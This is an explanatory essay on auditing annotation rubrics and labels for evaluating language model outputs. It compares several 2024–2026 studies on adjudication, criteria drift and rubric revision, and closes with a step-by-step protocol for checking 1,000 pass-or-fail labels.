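Two recent studies each use part of a good audit design. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of cases decided by written rules, such as an application that requires both residency and employment. A language model edited one piece of evidence in each case, and the researchers recorded whether the relevant condition still held and whether the decision changed.

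To check these labels, three reviewers examined 400 pairs of original and edited cases, drawn at random from 6,913. They first worked separately, without seeing one another's answers or the recorded labels for the edited cases, and then settled their disagreements. Their final answers matched the recorded condition in 363 cases and the recorded decision in 385.

This audit could find wrong labels for edited cases even where the earlier AI judgements had agreed, because it sampled pairs whether or not they disagreed. The 37 mistakes about conditions are 9% of the sample. Zhang and colleagues corrected the errors they found, but if the rate is the same in the 6,513 pairs outside the sample, those pairs would contain about 600 more such mistakes.

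The audit couldn't find errors in the original labels, because the researchers assumed those labels were correct. A fixed formula turned the conditions into a decision. If that formula had required either residency or employment when the real rule required both, the audit could have confirmed wrong decisions even when the reviewers judged every condition correctly.

*AFVE-Bench* (Chu, 2026) tested whether chatbots could rewrite a document around a new approach without mentioning the old one. For example, a guide to a new login system would fail if it began by contrasting the system with its predecessor. Two annotators separately labelled 4,204 responses, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements. The adjudicator recorded a judgement before seeing the annotators' labels, then looked at both sets in random order, made a final decision, gave a reason code and flagged any ambiguity.

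This procedure reduces the risk that the adjudicator will follow one of the annotators. It can find a recording or interpretation error made by only one of them, and the flags may reveal unclear rules. But the annotators agreed on about 3,560 responses when judging whether the old approach was still visible, and a mistake they shared on any of those would not have caused a dispute. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so the adjudicator's separate judgement can't show that both were wrong.

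A rubric error could have mattered a good deal here. Of the 472 responses that fully adopted the new approach but still showed the old one, 423 contained a contrast between the two. Chu counts contrasts as errors because the simulated users wanted stand-alone documents. If a team considered contrasts harmless, up to 90% of these responses would no longer count as failures, but adjudicators applying Chu's rule would never ask whether contrasts should count as errors.

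A stronger audit would combine Zhang and colleagues' random sampling with Chu's hidden labels, and give the checker the purpose instead of the rubric.

### Changing the rubric during labelling

Reviewers often notice a bad rule only after seeing many outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), which introduced the term "criteria drift", Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade a model's lists of names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any list containing an entry that wasn't a proper noun, but later asked only that most entries be proper nouns.

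This change could have repaired an unreasonable rule or lowered the standard to suit the model. The team has to decide which by going back to the rubric's purpose. Refusing to change a rule can also distort grades. One practitioner twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

If a team changes a rule after labelling 400 outputs, it has to redo every earlier label that the change could affect, including passes. Otherwise the file mixes labels from two rubrics, and a difference between early and late outputs may come from the rule change rather than the outputs themselves. Shankar and colleagues compare this relabelling to teachers adjusting a marking scheme and regrading. Recording which clause decided each label reduces the work, because the team can find the outputs that depended on the old wording. If the team adds a new criterion,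 it usually has to reread all 400 outputs, because nobody was looking for that fault before.

Early checks limit rework. For *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems with several images, senior reviewers re-evaluated a random 5% of the annotated or modified items each week, without knowing who had annotated them. Relabelling is much cheaper with an LLM judge, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends rerunning the annotation and recalculating agreement after every change to the instructions. Any human reference labels based on the old rubric also need updating.

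A revised rule needs testing on outputs that weren't used to revise it. Tai and Li tested revisions to a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. The original guidance allowed any body found with bullet wounds to count as an assassination. They required reports to indicate deliberate targeting and clarified the criteria for the category "other". On 1,045 new documents, the model's F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. They caution that a higher score shows better agreement with the reference labels but doesn't show that the new rule is correct.

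Revisions can also help one reader and confuse another. A change that Tai and Li designed for the Gemma model raised its score on one category by 0.044 but lowered the Llama model's by 0.029. Human reviewers may differ in the same way, so it is worth testing a new clause on someone who wasn't in the discussion that produced it.

In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), an expert answers questions about a label that has proved ambiguous, and a language model rewrites the label's definition. The model may take new rules only from the expert's answers and must leave open anything the expert hasn't settled, which is a good safeguard against invented rules. But the method uses disagreement between models to choose the questions, so it is unlikely to lead to questions about a definition that the models all misapply in the same way.

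### A protocol for 1,000 outputs

This sequence combines the designs above for a batch of pass-or-fail labels. The sample sizes are starting points, and a team should adjust them to the consequences of a wrong label.

1. **State the purpose.** Write down what the labels are for, and have somebody who will use the results approve it. Two people then draft separate rubrics, two reviewers apply both to 50 spare outputs, and the team settles the differences in a single rubric.
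2. **Practise aloud.** The reviewers work through another 30 spare outputs as caller and recorder, swapping after 15. Read-and-record review helps here because each reviewer hears how the other interprets the rules before any label counts.
3. **Prepare the batch.** Fix the wording of the rubric and give it a version number. Add 20 outputs with known answers and 20 with planted faults, including some faults that the rubric doesn't mention, and shuffle everything.
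4. **Label separately.** Both reviewers label all 1,040 outputs on a form that shows one output at a time. They record the clause that decided each label and can tick "rubric does not fit" and give a reason.
5. **Settle disagreements.** An adjudicator judges each disputed output before seeing the two labels. Read-and-record is useful again, because a recorder can enter the final label and reason and read them back, and nobody else may check these entries.
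6. **Check agreed labels.** Draw 100 at random, plus about 20 from rare verdicts. A reader who knows the purpose but hasn't seen the rubric judges the outputs without seeing their labels.
7. **Look for a common cause.** Examine that reader's disputes alongside the reviewers' objections and their mistakes on known and planted outputs. If the same clause keeps appearing, compare it with the purpose.
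8. **Repair and relabel.** If the clause is wrong, revise it and have both reviewers redo every output it could affect. Then have another reader without the rubric check a fresh sample of 60 agreed labels.
9. **Publish the counts.** Report how many agreed labels the readers checked and how many were wrong, with the confidence interval, alongside kappa and any changes to the rubric.

At the disagreement rate in the worked example, steps 1 to 7 take about 2,700 reviewer-turns, not counting any relabelling. Read-and-record review with two full passes takes 4,000. During the main labelling, a recorder is worth using only when the caller can't easily type, for example while following a long agent log across several screens.

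Step 4 accounts for more than three-quarters of the turns, so a team with less money could have the second reviewer label only 300 of the outputs. The team should still do step 6 in full, drawing the sample from every label that nobody has disputed. That step takes only about 120 turns, and labelling by a second reviewer with the same rubric can't replace it.
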